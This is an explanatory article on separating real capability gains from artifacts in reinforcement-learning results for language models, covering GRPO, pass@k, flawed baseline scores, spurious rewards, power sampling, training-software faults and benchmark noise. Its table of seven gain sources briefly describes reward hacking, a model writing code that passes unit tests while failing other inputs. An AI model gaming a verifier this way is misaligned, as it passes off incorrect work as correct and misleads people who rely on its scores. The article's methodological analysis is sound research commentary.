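# Separating real capability gains from artifacts in reported reinforcement learning results

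## How a reinforcement learning result is produced, and seven things that can raise the score

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It produces an answer by sampling one token after another from these probabilities. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, which produces a "base model", and then train it further, often with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns the attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely.

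In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check. For a maths question, a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. For a programming task, it runs unit tests, short programs that check whether the submitted code gives the right outputs. The method is cheap to run and needs no human graders. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such checks, traces the term RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

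Papers on RLVR usually report a benchmark score before and after training and credit the difference to the training. The score may rise because the model learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or only because it learned to write its answers where the checking program looks for them. The need to tell such causes apart became clearer in 2025, when researchers raised the maths scores of one family of models with rewards assigned at random. Doing so requires some knowledge of how training works and how testers arrive at the two scores.

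### The training loop

Training begins from a starting model, which may be a base model or one that has already had some further training. One round of the loop runs as follows:

1. The trainer picks a question with a known answer.
2. The model writes a group of complete answers to it, or rollouts. Each contains a chain of thought (written reasoning) and then a final answer. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ.
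3. The verifier, the program or model that decides whether an answer earns the reward, gives each rollout a 1 if its final answer is correct and a 0 if not.
4. The algorithm converts the rewards into "advantages", which express how much better or worse each rollout did than the rest of its group.
5. The algorithm updates the model, making the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those of rollouts with negative advantages less probable.

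Real systems process many questions at once. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 512 questions per round with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts.

For step 4, most open work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The algorithm first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on an earlier mathematical model from DeepSeek. Its formula is short:

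advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of four rollouts where only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct rollout and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or about 0.433. The correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative update rule, points out that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, which have the same three-to-one proportion. The formula cancels the scale of the rewards, so the advantages would still be 1.73 and −0.58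 if wrong answers received −1 instead of 0, as they do in *DAPO*.

GRPO in this form assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so it cannot single out the step that made the answer right. If a rollout reaches the correct number through muddled reasoning or a guess, training makes that reasoning or guess more probable along with the rest of the rollout. The same happens when the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

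When all rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question in that round. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the question and G is the number of rollouts in the group. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing a success, and a larger group doesn't help if the model never solves the question. Bay and Yearick also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a GRPO update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when half the rollouts are correct.

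This gives some reason to expect RLVR to strengthen skills a model already has more readily than it creates new ones. The reason is not conclusive, because an update from one question changes parameters that the model uses on all the others, and the model may later be able to solve a question it had no realistic chance of solving at the start of training.

### Clipping

Trainers usually make several updates from one batch of rollouts (*DAPO* makes 16). After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts, and repeated updates in the same direction can change it too much. GRPO therefore uses a safeguard from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017).

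The safeguard, clipping, uses the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the rollout. With the common limit of 0.2, if the rollout has a positive advantage, the algorithm stops giving credit for making the token more probable once the ratio passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, it stops giving credit for making the token less probable once the ratio falls below 0.8. The ratio can still drift past these limits. Clipping doesn't apply when the ratio moves in the wrong direction, so later updates can correct it.

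The limit is proportional, which makes it much tighter for rare tokens. In *DAPO*'s example, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 to give rare tokens more room.

### How testers measure a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and the usual score is the percentage that a model answers correctly. Four maths benchmarks come up again and again in this literature:

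- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, of which about 1,000 are for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH-500 has 500 competition-level problems, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, drew at random from the test set of a larger collection, MATH.
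- AMC'23 has 40 questions from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, which are contests for school students.
- AIME'24 has the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The Mathematical Association of America, or MAA, describes this exam as much harder than the AMC and offers it to students who excelled there. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

One question is worth 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500, 2.5 on AMC'23 and 3.3 on AIME'24.

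The score also depends on the prompt the tester puts around each question. The prompt may include worked examples and instructions to reason step by step or put the final answer in a box. The tester may also add a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Models trained for conversation are designed to receive these markers, but a base model may do better without them.

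The sampling temperature controls how closely the model keeps to its most probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always writes the most probable token, at 1 it samples from its unaltered probabilities, and values in between favour the likelier tokens. A related setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up a given share of the total probability, such as 95%. The token limit caps the length of an answer. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning has given no final answer and usually gets no credit, even if its reasoning was sound.

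Another program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. If it compares strings of characters, it may treat equal answers as different, such as "1/2" and "0.5", an example from Gupta and Joshi. Finally, the score depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices during sampling, because the same model gives different answers with different seeds. To reduce this effect, *DAPO* runs the whole AIME test 32 times and reports the average.

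These settings vary widely from paper to paper. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings used for 21 openly available reasoning models. Temperatures range from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of answers per question from 1 to 64.

Comparing a model before and after training can be unfair even when both tests use the same settings. Training may have used one particular prompt thousands of times, while the starting model is given it for the first time in the test. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing temperature and top-p separately for each model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same prompt for both models and leaves out worked examples, which could influence the base model's reasoning. Shared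 settings show what changed under those exact conditions, while separate settings come closer to measuring what each model can do, provided the tester puts equal effort into finding good ones for both.

### One attempt or many

Most headline scores are pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so it gives a model credit for problems it can solve but usually does not.

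Drawing exactly k answers and noting whether any is correct gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes 10 answers to a question and 2 are correct. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five answers, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them consist of wrong answers only. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.2. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions.

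Chen and colleagues show that computing 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67 from the observed success rate of 0.2 gives a biased estimate, which is too low on average. They also advise choosing the temperature to suit k. A higher temperature tends to be better for large k because it makes the answers more varied, and only one of them has to be right.

A made-up benchmark of two questions shows what the second measure adds. The starting model solves question A in 20% of attempts and never solves question B, so its pass@1 is 10%. After training, it solves A every time but still never solves B, so pass@1 rises 40 points to 50%. But the starting model's pass@20 was already about 49%, because twenty attempts almost always include a correct answer to A. Training made the model far more reliable on A but did not enable it to solve a new question.

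When k is large, a model can get a correct answer by chance. A program that guessed a random number from 0 to 999 each time would have a 63% chance of getting the right answer to an AIME problem at least once in 1,000 guesses. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Saying that a model "could not solve" a problem therefore has a clear meaning only when the number of attempts is stated, and researchers disagree about what comparisons at large k show about ability.

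### Seven sources of an increase

An increase in a reported score can come from any of seven sources. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| A starting score measured too low | A poor prompt gives the starting model 40%, where a better one would have given 55%. Training brings it to 58%, and the paper reports a gain of 18 points instead of 3. |
| Chance | On a 30-question exam, the trained model happens to get two extra questions right in the one run that counts, which adds 6.7 points. |
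| Format learning | The starting model wrote correct answers in the middle of a sentence. The trained model puts them in the box where the verifier looks. |
| Elicitation | The starting model solved a problem in 3 of 10 attempts, and the trained model solves it in 9 of 10. |
| Recalled test answers | The test question and its answer were in the pretraining text, and training makes the model more likely to write the remembered answer. |
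| Exploited verifier errors | The model writes code that returns the right outputs for the inputs in the unit tests and fails on all others. |
| New ability | The starting model failed a problem in all of 1,000 attempts, with several suitable prompts. The trained model solves it half the time. |

Elicitation means making a model do more reliably what it could already do, and it is often useful. Someone who asks a question once and acts on the answer is much better off with a model that is right 90% of the time than with one that is right 30%. But showing that a model can now solve problems it could not solve before requires different evidence.

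Several of these sources can act in the same experiment, and their effects can overlap. If a starting model loses points because it puts its answers in the wrong place, a clearer prompt might recover them without any training. Those points can then be attributed to a starting score measured too low, if one looks at the test, or to format learning, if one looks at the change in the model. Recall and elicitation can be just as hard to separate, since a model that becomes more consistent may be reasoning or reciting more consistently. Chance can also hide a real gain.

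Forecasts of what more training will achieve depend on the source of a gain. A gain that came from chance or leaked answers cannot support a forecast. Yue and colleagues describe a widespread belief that RLVR will let language models keep improving themselves, much as earlier reinforcement learning systems discovered new strategies in games such as Go. If RLVR does create new abilities, longer training on harder problems may continue to extend what models can do. If it mainly elicits existing ones, progress should slow as pass@1 approaches the share of problems that the starting model could already solve in many attempts. Going further would take a better starting model or a different training method.

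The source of a gain matters just as much to a developer with a limited budget. If most of the gain comes from format, a better prompt or a few training examples may achieve it at a fraction of the cost. If the developer needs abilities that the model lacks, distillation, which means training on answers written by a stronger model, may be the better choice. If the gain comes from exploiting verifier errors, more training of the same kind can make the model worse even as its score rises.

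## The 2025 audit of seven papers' starting scores

A starting score measured too low is the easiest of these sources for outsiders to check, because the starting models are usually public and several groups have tested them. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared such scores for seven popular reinforcement learning papers in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They found that most of the seven reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised tests, which left it unclear how much the training had added. They wrote that in quite a few cases the trained model scored below a correctly tested starting model.

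### The seven papers

Several of the papers reported that a model could get better at maths with few or no correct answers to learn from. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) even reported large gains from rewards assigned at random. The table is based on *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, in which the blog Baobao Algorithm Notes summarised the audit's complaint about each starting score.

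| Paper | What the training rewarded | Complaint about the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards* | Correct answers and, for comparison, random, wrong or merely well-formatted ones | Far below other measurements of the same model |
| *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* | The model's confidence in its own output | The model did not follow the answer format that the GSM8K test required |
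| *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* | Correct answers to a single question | Unsuitable temperature, and different test procedures before and after training |
| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | The model's certainty about its own answers | No worked examples in the prompt, and a poor output format |
| *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* | A high probability for the reference answer | Temperature 0, which the model's documentation advises against |
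| *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* | Probabilities concentrated on few tokens | Temperature too low |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Agreement among the model's own answers | Lower than scores measured elsewhere |

Chandak and colleagues compared each reported starting score with the one in the official releases of Qwen, the Alibaba model family that most of this work uses, or in the standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. They did not run the models themselves. Where a paper described its settings, they tried to guess what had gone wrong. Prabhu is an author of both the audit and the standardised tests.

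The standardised tests give the model only the question, while Alibaba's also include worked examples in the prompt. The audit concedes that comparing a trained model without examples to a starting model with them is not fully fair. But it argues that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

### The disputed 49.4%

The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, pretrained with an emphasis on maths. Shao and colleagues measured it at 49.4% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The auditors later pointed to two more papers, on the training methods Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, that report 64.8% and 63.6%.

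The difference in starting scores is large enough to change the result. Training on correct answers took the model from 49.4% to 78.5%, a gain of 29.1 points. If the starting score were 64.3%, the gain would be 14.2 points. With random rewards, the gain would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5.

Both groups also tested three other Qwen base models on MATH-500, and the gap between their results varies widely:

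| Starting model | Shao and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 51.7% | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 64.6% | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 3.3% | 0.3 |

A higher starting score does not always erase the gain. The paper on training with one example reports a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Measured from the standardised starting score of 51.7%, the gain would still be about 22 points.

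In three cases the trained model seems to be no better than a well-tested starting model, or worse. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the starting model in the confidence paper beats the trained one on GSM8K when the test uses the usual boxed answer format, and the model in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* does not beat the official score of its starting model. The summary gives no figures for either. In the third case, Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer that contained a box, whatever was in it, and the model reached 63.2%, just below the starting model's 64.3%. The audit quotes an earlier version of their results, in which the gain from this reward was 16.4 points instead of 13.8, which would put the trained model just above the starting model.

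Alibaba reports only 55.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even with four worked examples in the prompt. A commenter in the online discussion of the audit cited this figure as a reason to find 49.4% believable. The auditors replied that 55.4% refers to the full MATH test set, not MATH-500. That is correct, but MATH-500 is a random sample of the full set, and sampling 500 questions would typically shift the score by only about 2 points. Differences in test settings probably account for most of the gap between 55.4% and 64.3%, so the official score may be too low as well.

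### Would a better test also raise the trained model's score?

The same commenter raised a more serious problem, which is that a better test setup might also raise the trained model's score. If it added 15 points to both the starting model's score and the trained model's, the gain would not change. Checking this requires testing both models in the same setup, which the audit had not done. The auditors agreed that this would be ideal, but said that to their knowledge the papers had not released their trained models.

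Some indirect evidence suggests that a standardised setup would raise the starting model's score more than the trained model's. Hochlehnert and colleagues used such a setup to test three public models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. These models scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the starting model. Shao and colleagues report 78.5% for their own model trained on correct answers, in a setup that gave its starting model only 49.4%. If the standardised setup added 15 points to trained models as well, one would expect them to score above 90%. The training recipes differ, so this comparison is no substitute for testing the same weights in both setups.

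Using the same setup for every model can also lower trained models' scores. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested seven public models trained with reinforcement learning, none of them from the audited papers. Of the 14 scores it compared with published ones, eight fell and six rose. The largest fall was Open-RS3's on AIME'24, from 46.7% to 30.9%, and the largest rise was 6.4 points. Some of the published scores used a different number of attempts or another way of averaging, so the changes do not all come from prompts and sampling settings.

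Neither set of tests includes a model trained on random rewards or on its own confidence, the cases where the audit's doubts matter most. The Spurious Rewards team reports that its findings hold across several prompts. It has since published its models, so other groups can now run the missing comparison for that paper.

In the discussion, the audit's authors accepted the commenter's more modest reading that the seven papers give too little evidence for confidence in their conclusions, though those conclusions may still be true. They left open whether training has improved reasoning when a change of prompt or temperature alone can raise the score. Shao and colleagues have moved in the same direction, warning in the abstract of their February 2026 revision that even random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving capability.

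### How far a prompt can move the score

The 49.4% was measured with Alibaba's standard system prompt, a general instruction that precedes the question. Shao and colleagues also forced the model to begin each answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The model could not run code, so it had to predict what its programs would print. The same sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.2% to 60.4%, but it lowered the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2% and Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

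An irrelevant prompt worked even better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Spurious Rewards team gave the model meaningless filler text from lipsum, a LaTeX command used to test page layouts. The score rose to about 69%, which was 19.4 points higher than with the standard prompt and higher than with any existing prompt the team tried, including the one from the standardised tests.

Training on random rewards had added 21.4 points, so filler text produced a gain about nine-tenths as large without changing the model's parameters. The two may work in different ways, but anyone who credits such a gain to training has to show that a prompt could not have produced it.

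### How strong an untrained comparison should be

If filler text can add 19 points, 64.3% is not the model's true starting score either, and a tester could keep looking for better prompts. But a tester who tries hundreds of prompts on the test questions and keeps the best will choose one that suits those questions partly by luck. It is safer to choose the prompt on separate questions and then run the test once.

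The amount of effort that should go into getting good answers from the starting model also depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether to train needs to know what the starting model can do with a good prompt, a suitable temperature and a similar amount of computation per answer. If the claim is that training created a new ability, the comparison can reasonably use far more computation, because the question is whether the starting model can produce such answers at all.

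In *Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025), Karan and Du tested how much extra computation can achieve. They suspected that reinforcement learning mostly "sharpens" a model, making answers that were already probable more probable. If so, it should be possible to sharpen the model's output directly, without training, an answer key or a verifier.

Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each complete answer x with a probability proportional to

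p(x)^α

where p(x) is the probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer. They set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Low-temperature sampling also favours probable text, but it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model has three possible answers. One begins with token A and has a probability of 0.4, and the other two begin with token B and have a probability of 0.3 each. Raising the first-token probabilities to the fourth power gives 0.4^4 = 0.0256 for A and 0.6^4 = 0.1296 for B, so the model starts with B 84% of the time and usually doesn't produce the most probable answer. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power. This gives 0.0256 for the first answer and 0.3^4 = 0.0081 for each of the others, so the first comes up 61% of the time.

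No computer can list every possible answer to work out these probabilities exactly. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical technique:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The new version replaces the old one with probability min(1, [p(new)^4 × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^4 × q(new | old)]). Here q(new | old) is the chance that a rewrite turns the old version into the new one. Including it corrects for the fact that rewriting produces some texts more often than others.
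4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

They compared the method with GRPO training on questions from the MATH collection. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions).

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
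|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Starting model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Starting model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, GRPO scores 28.9 points above ordinary sampling. A lower temperature alone recovers 19.4 of those points, and power sampling recovers 25.2. Most of the gain was therefore available from the starting model's own probabilities. On HumanEval, power sampling leads GRPO by six problems. On Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling again scores slightly below GRPO on MATH-500, with 70.6% against 74.0%. Power sampling beats GRPO by ten points on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but GRPO had barely improved that model, so the result is weak evidence of what good training can do.

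A low temperature helped here, even though low temperatures had depressed some starting scores, according to the audit. Hochlehnert and colleagues did find that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy on nine models that had already learned to reason at length. The best temperature seems to vary by model.

With ten rewrites per block and an average answer of 679 tokens, power sampling generates 10 × 679 / (4 × 192), or about 8.84, times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that answering a set of questions this way takes roughly as much generation as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size, with eight rollouts per question. But training happens once, while power sampling requires the extra generation for every answer. The GRPO model in the table answers with ordinary sampling, so power sampling uses more computation at test time in this comparison.

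### When the comparison model is badly trained

Many papers compare a new method with another trained model as well as with the starting model. Even a perfect test can make the comparison between trained models misleading, because a fault in the training software may have made the other model worse than it should be. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two such faults behind a series of published results.

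The papers studied how to combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, in this case from DeepSeek-R1. The standard recipe is SFT followed by reinforcement learning. "Mixed-policy" methods blend the two in a single stage, and their inventors reported better scores than the standard recipe achieved.

The more damaging fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, trainers often split a batch of examples into smaller pieces. They compute a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters) for each piece, add the gradients together and update the model once. When a certain memory-saving option was on, DeepSpeed used only the first piece's gradient and gave no error message. The fault had been there since September 2024.

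OpenRLHF, a framework built on DeepSpeed, had another fault. It averaged the training loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages, although the batches contained different numbers of answer tokens. If one batch had 100 and another had 900, a token in the first counted nine times as much as one in the second.

With both faults, SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% across six benchmarks. Correcting the averaging alone raised this to 49.1%, correcting DeepSpeed alone raised it to 53.4%, and correcting both raised it to 54.0%. SFT in verl, a framework that does not use DeepSpeed, reached 53.8%, which is good evidence that the two corrections were right. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, so the DeepSpeed fault lowered only the scores of the baselines they were compared with.

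The corrected standard recipe averaged 57.0% on six maths benchmarks. SRFT, the best published mixed-policy method, averaged 53.2%, so a reported advantage became a deficit of 3.8 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard recipe scored 43.7%, against 21.5% for the best competitor. With only 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, the recipe still reached 55.6% on the Qwen model and took less computation than either of the two mixed-policy methods that Limozin and colleagues reran.

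SRFT's comparison model had a poor training setting rather than a software fault. Its SFT used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers did. Better settings raised SFT's score from 48.3% to 53.8% and cut SRFT's lead over it from 7.6 points to 2.1.

Limozin and colleagues reran each of those two methods only once and took the other three methods' scores from the original papers. On science and general-knowledge tests, SRFT still leads the corrected recipe by 62.5% to 59.9%. Two of the five papers do not fully describe their SFT setup, so the diagnosis of those two relies partly on assumption. A mixed-policy stage might also improve a model that has already had correct SFT, but none of the five papers tried this.

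## How much of a gain on a 30-question benchmark is chance

Even with a fair starting score and correct training software, part of a gain may be luck. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine public reasoning models, six with about 1.5 billion parameters and three with about 7 billion. They ran each model 20 times on AIME'24, AMC'23 and MATH-500, changing only the random seed. A single model's score varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23.

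The paper describes this variation as a standard deviation of "5 to 15 percentage points", but the upper figure is almost certainly a range, the distance between a model's best and worst runs. A standard deviation is the typical distance from the average. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation is largest when the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, which gives √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. The paper's results table, based on ten runs per model, lists standard deviations on AIME'24 from 0 to 8.9 points, mostly between 3 and 7. The best and worst of 20 runs are typically about 3.7 standard deviations apart, so a range of 15 points implies a standard deviation of about 4. A reader who mistook 15 points for the standard deviation would dismiss almost every gain on this exam, including some that hold up.

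### Three kinds of variation

The seed experiment captures only one kind of luck:

| What varies | Example | Do more evaluation seeds reduce it? | What does reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions on the test | This year's exam happens to suit the model | No | More questions, or testing both models on the same ones |
| The sampled answers | The model solves a problem in this attempt but would fail in the next | Yes | More answers per question |
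| The training run | Another run of the same recipe would have produced a better model | No | Repeating the training |

The usual standard error covers questions and answers together. It estimates how far a score typically lies from the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For right-or-wrong questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

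where p is the score and n the number of questions. At 30% on 30 questions this is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or 8.4 points. For the difference between two independent scores of this kind, it is √(8.4² + 8.4²), or 11.8 points. By the common 95% standard, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That is 23 points here, or seven questions.

Even this may be too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard error bars are far too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case of a score of zero, the usual formula gives an error of zero, but a model that solves 9% of such questions would miss all 30 about 6% of the time.

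To see what repeated testing can achieve, Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts:

variance = (V + S / K) / n

V is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions, S is the average variance from sampling one answer, and K is the number of answers per question. Only S's contribution to the standard error shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. With 30 questions, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points for one answer per question, 5.8 for ten, and 5.3 for an unlimited number.

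The same split applies to a real model. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's solutions, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. The full standard error at that score is 8.3 points, so the choice of questions contributes √(8.3² − 4.8²), or nearly 7 points. Averaging ten runs, the minimum Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for small benchmarks, cuts the 4.8 points to 1.5 but doesn't reduce the nearly 7 points from the choice of questions.

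Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises papers that report only the variation between seeds, because this leaves out the luck of which questions were chosen. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each gives the same answers every time. Repeated runs would show no variation, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the original 100 questions, but most people use a benchmark to judge a broader ability.

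### What pairing saves

When two models take the same test, a hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of the luck in which questions were chosen cancels out of the difference. The correct standard error of that difference therefore comes from the differences between the models' results on each question. If both scores have the same standard error and the results have a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the error of the difference by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 would cut it from 11.8 points to 8.4. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a similar pattern on many benchmarks, where the paired error of a difference is about as large as the error of one model's score.

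Suppose a starting model solves 9 of 30 questions and the trained model solves 12, including 8 of the original 9. The gain is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 12.2 points if the two scores are treated as independent. A paired calculation, which compares the models question by question (four gained, one lost, 25 unchanged), gives a standard error of just over 7 points.

That is a large reduction, but chance could still easily produce the gain. The models disagree on only five questions, and five coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as four to one 37.5% of the time. This comparison is called a sign test, and to pass it at the 95% standard, a trained model would have to gain at least six questions and lose none. On a 30-question exam with one answer per question, that is a gain of 20 points.

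Pairing works best with repeated sampling. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two single runs typically need to differ by 11 points to pass the 95% standard. Either pairing or averaging repeated samples lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. If AIME'24 behaved like HumanEval, having only 30 questions would raise the threshold with both methods to roughly 5 to 9 points.

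Comparisons before and after training may be even more precise, because the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The choice of questions contributed only about a sixth as much error to the paired difference as answer sampling did, so averaging over repeated answers to each question could remove most of the total error.

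### Temperature 0 and different machines

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove sampling luck with less compute, because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase question luck. On a true-or-false test, a model that answers a question correctly 51% of the time would always get it right at temperature 0, and one that answers it correctly 49% of the time would always get it wrong. If the chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this change would triple the part of the variance that repeated runs cannot remove.

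Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers on different machines. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the AIME'24 scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. (An estimate from 12 runs can slightly exceed the theoretical limit of 9.1.) When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same model with ordinary sampling, the standard deviation across ten runs was only 6.3 points.

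The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the hardware and batch size. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of a long chain of thought may then differ. The variation on AIME'24 disappeared with 32-bit numbers. On MATH-500, which is much larger, the variation was only about 1 point even in BF16.

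Averaging over seeds does not fully remove such effects. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24. If each cluster's score averaged ten runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest and lowest of the five averages would typically differ by nearly 4 points by chance, so hardware probably accounts for some of the gap. They also compared two testing programs. One model scored 26.6% in both, while another scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other, a difference that could be chance because each score came from only three runs.

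The settings evaluators choose matter at least as much as chance. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and varying top-p moved it by up to 8. Lower token limits also reduced scores. Averaging over more seeds cannot remove the effect of a difference in settings.

### Published gains under one setup

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models using the same testing program and type of processor, choosing temperature and top-p for each model. They averaged ten runs on the AIME and AMC exams and three on larger benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, including those for the 2025 AIME, which also has 30 questions.

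| Model | Role or training method | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting model | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
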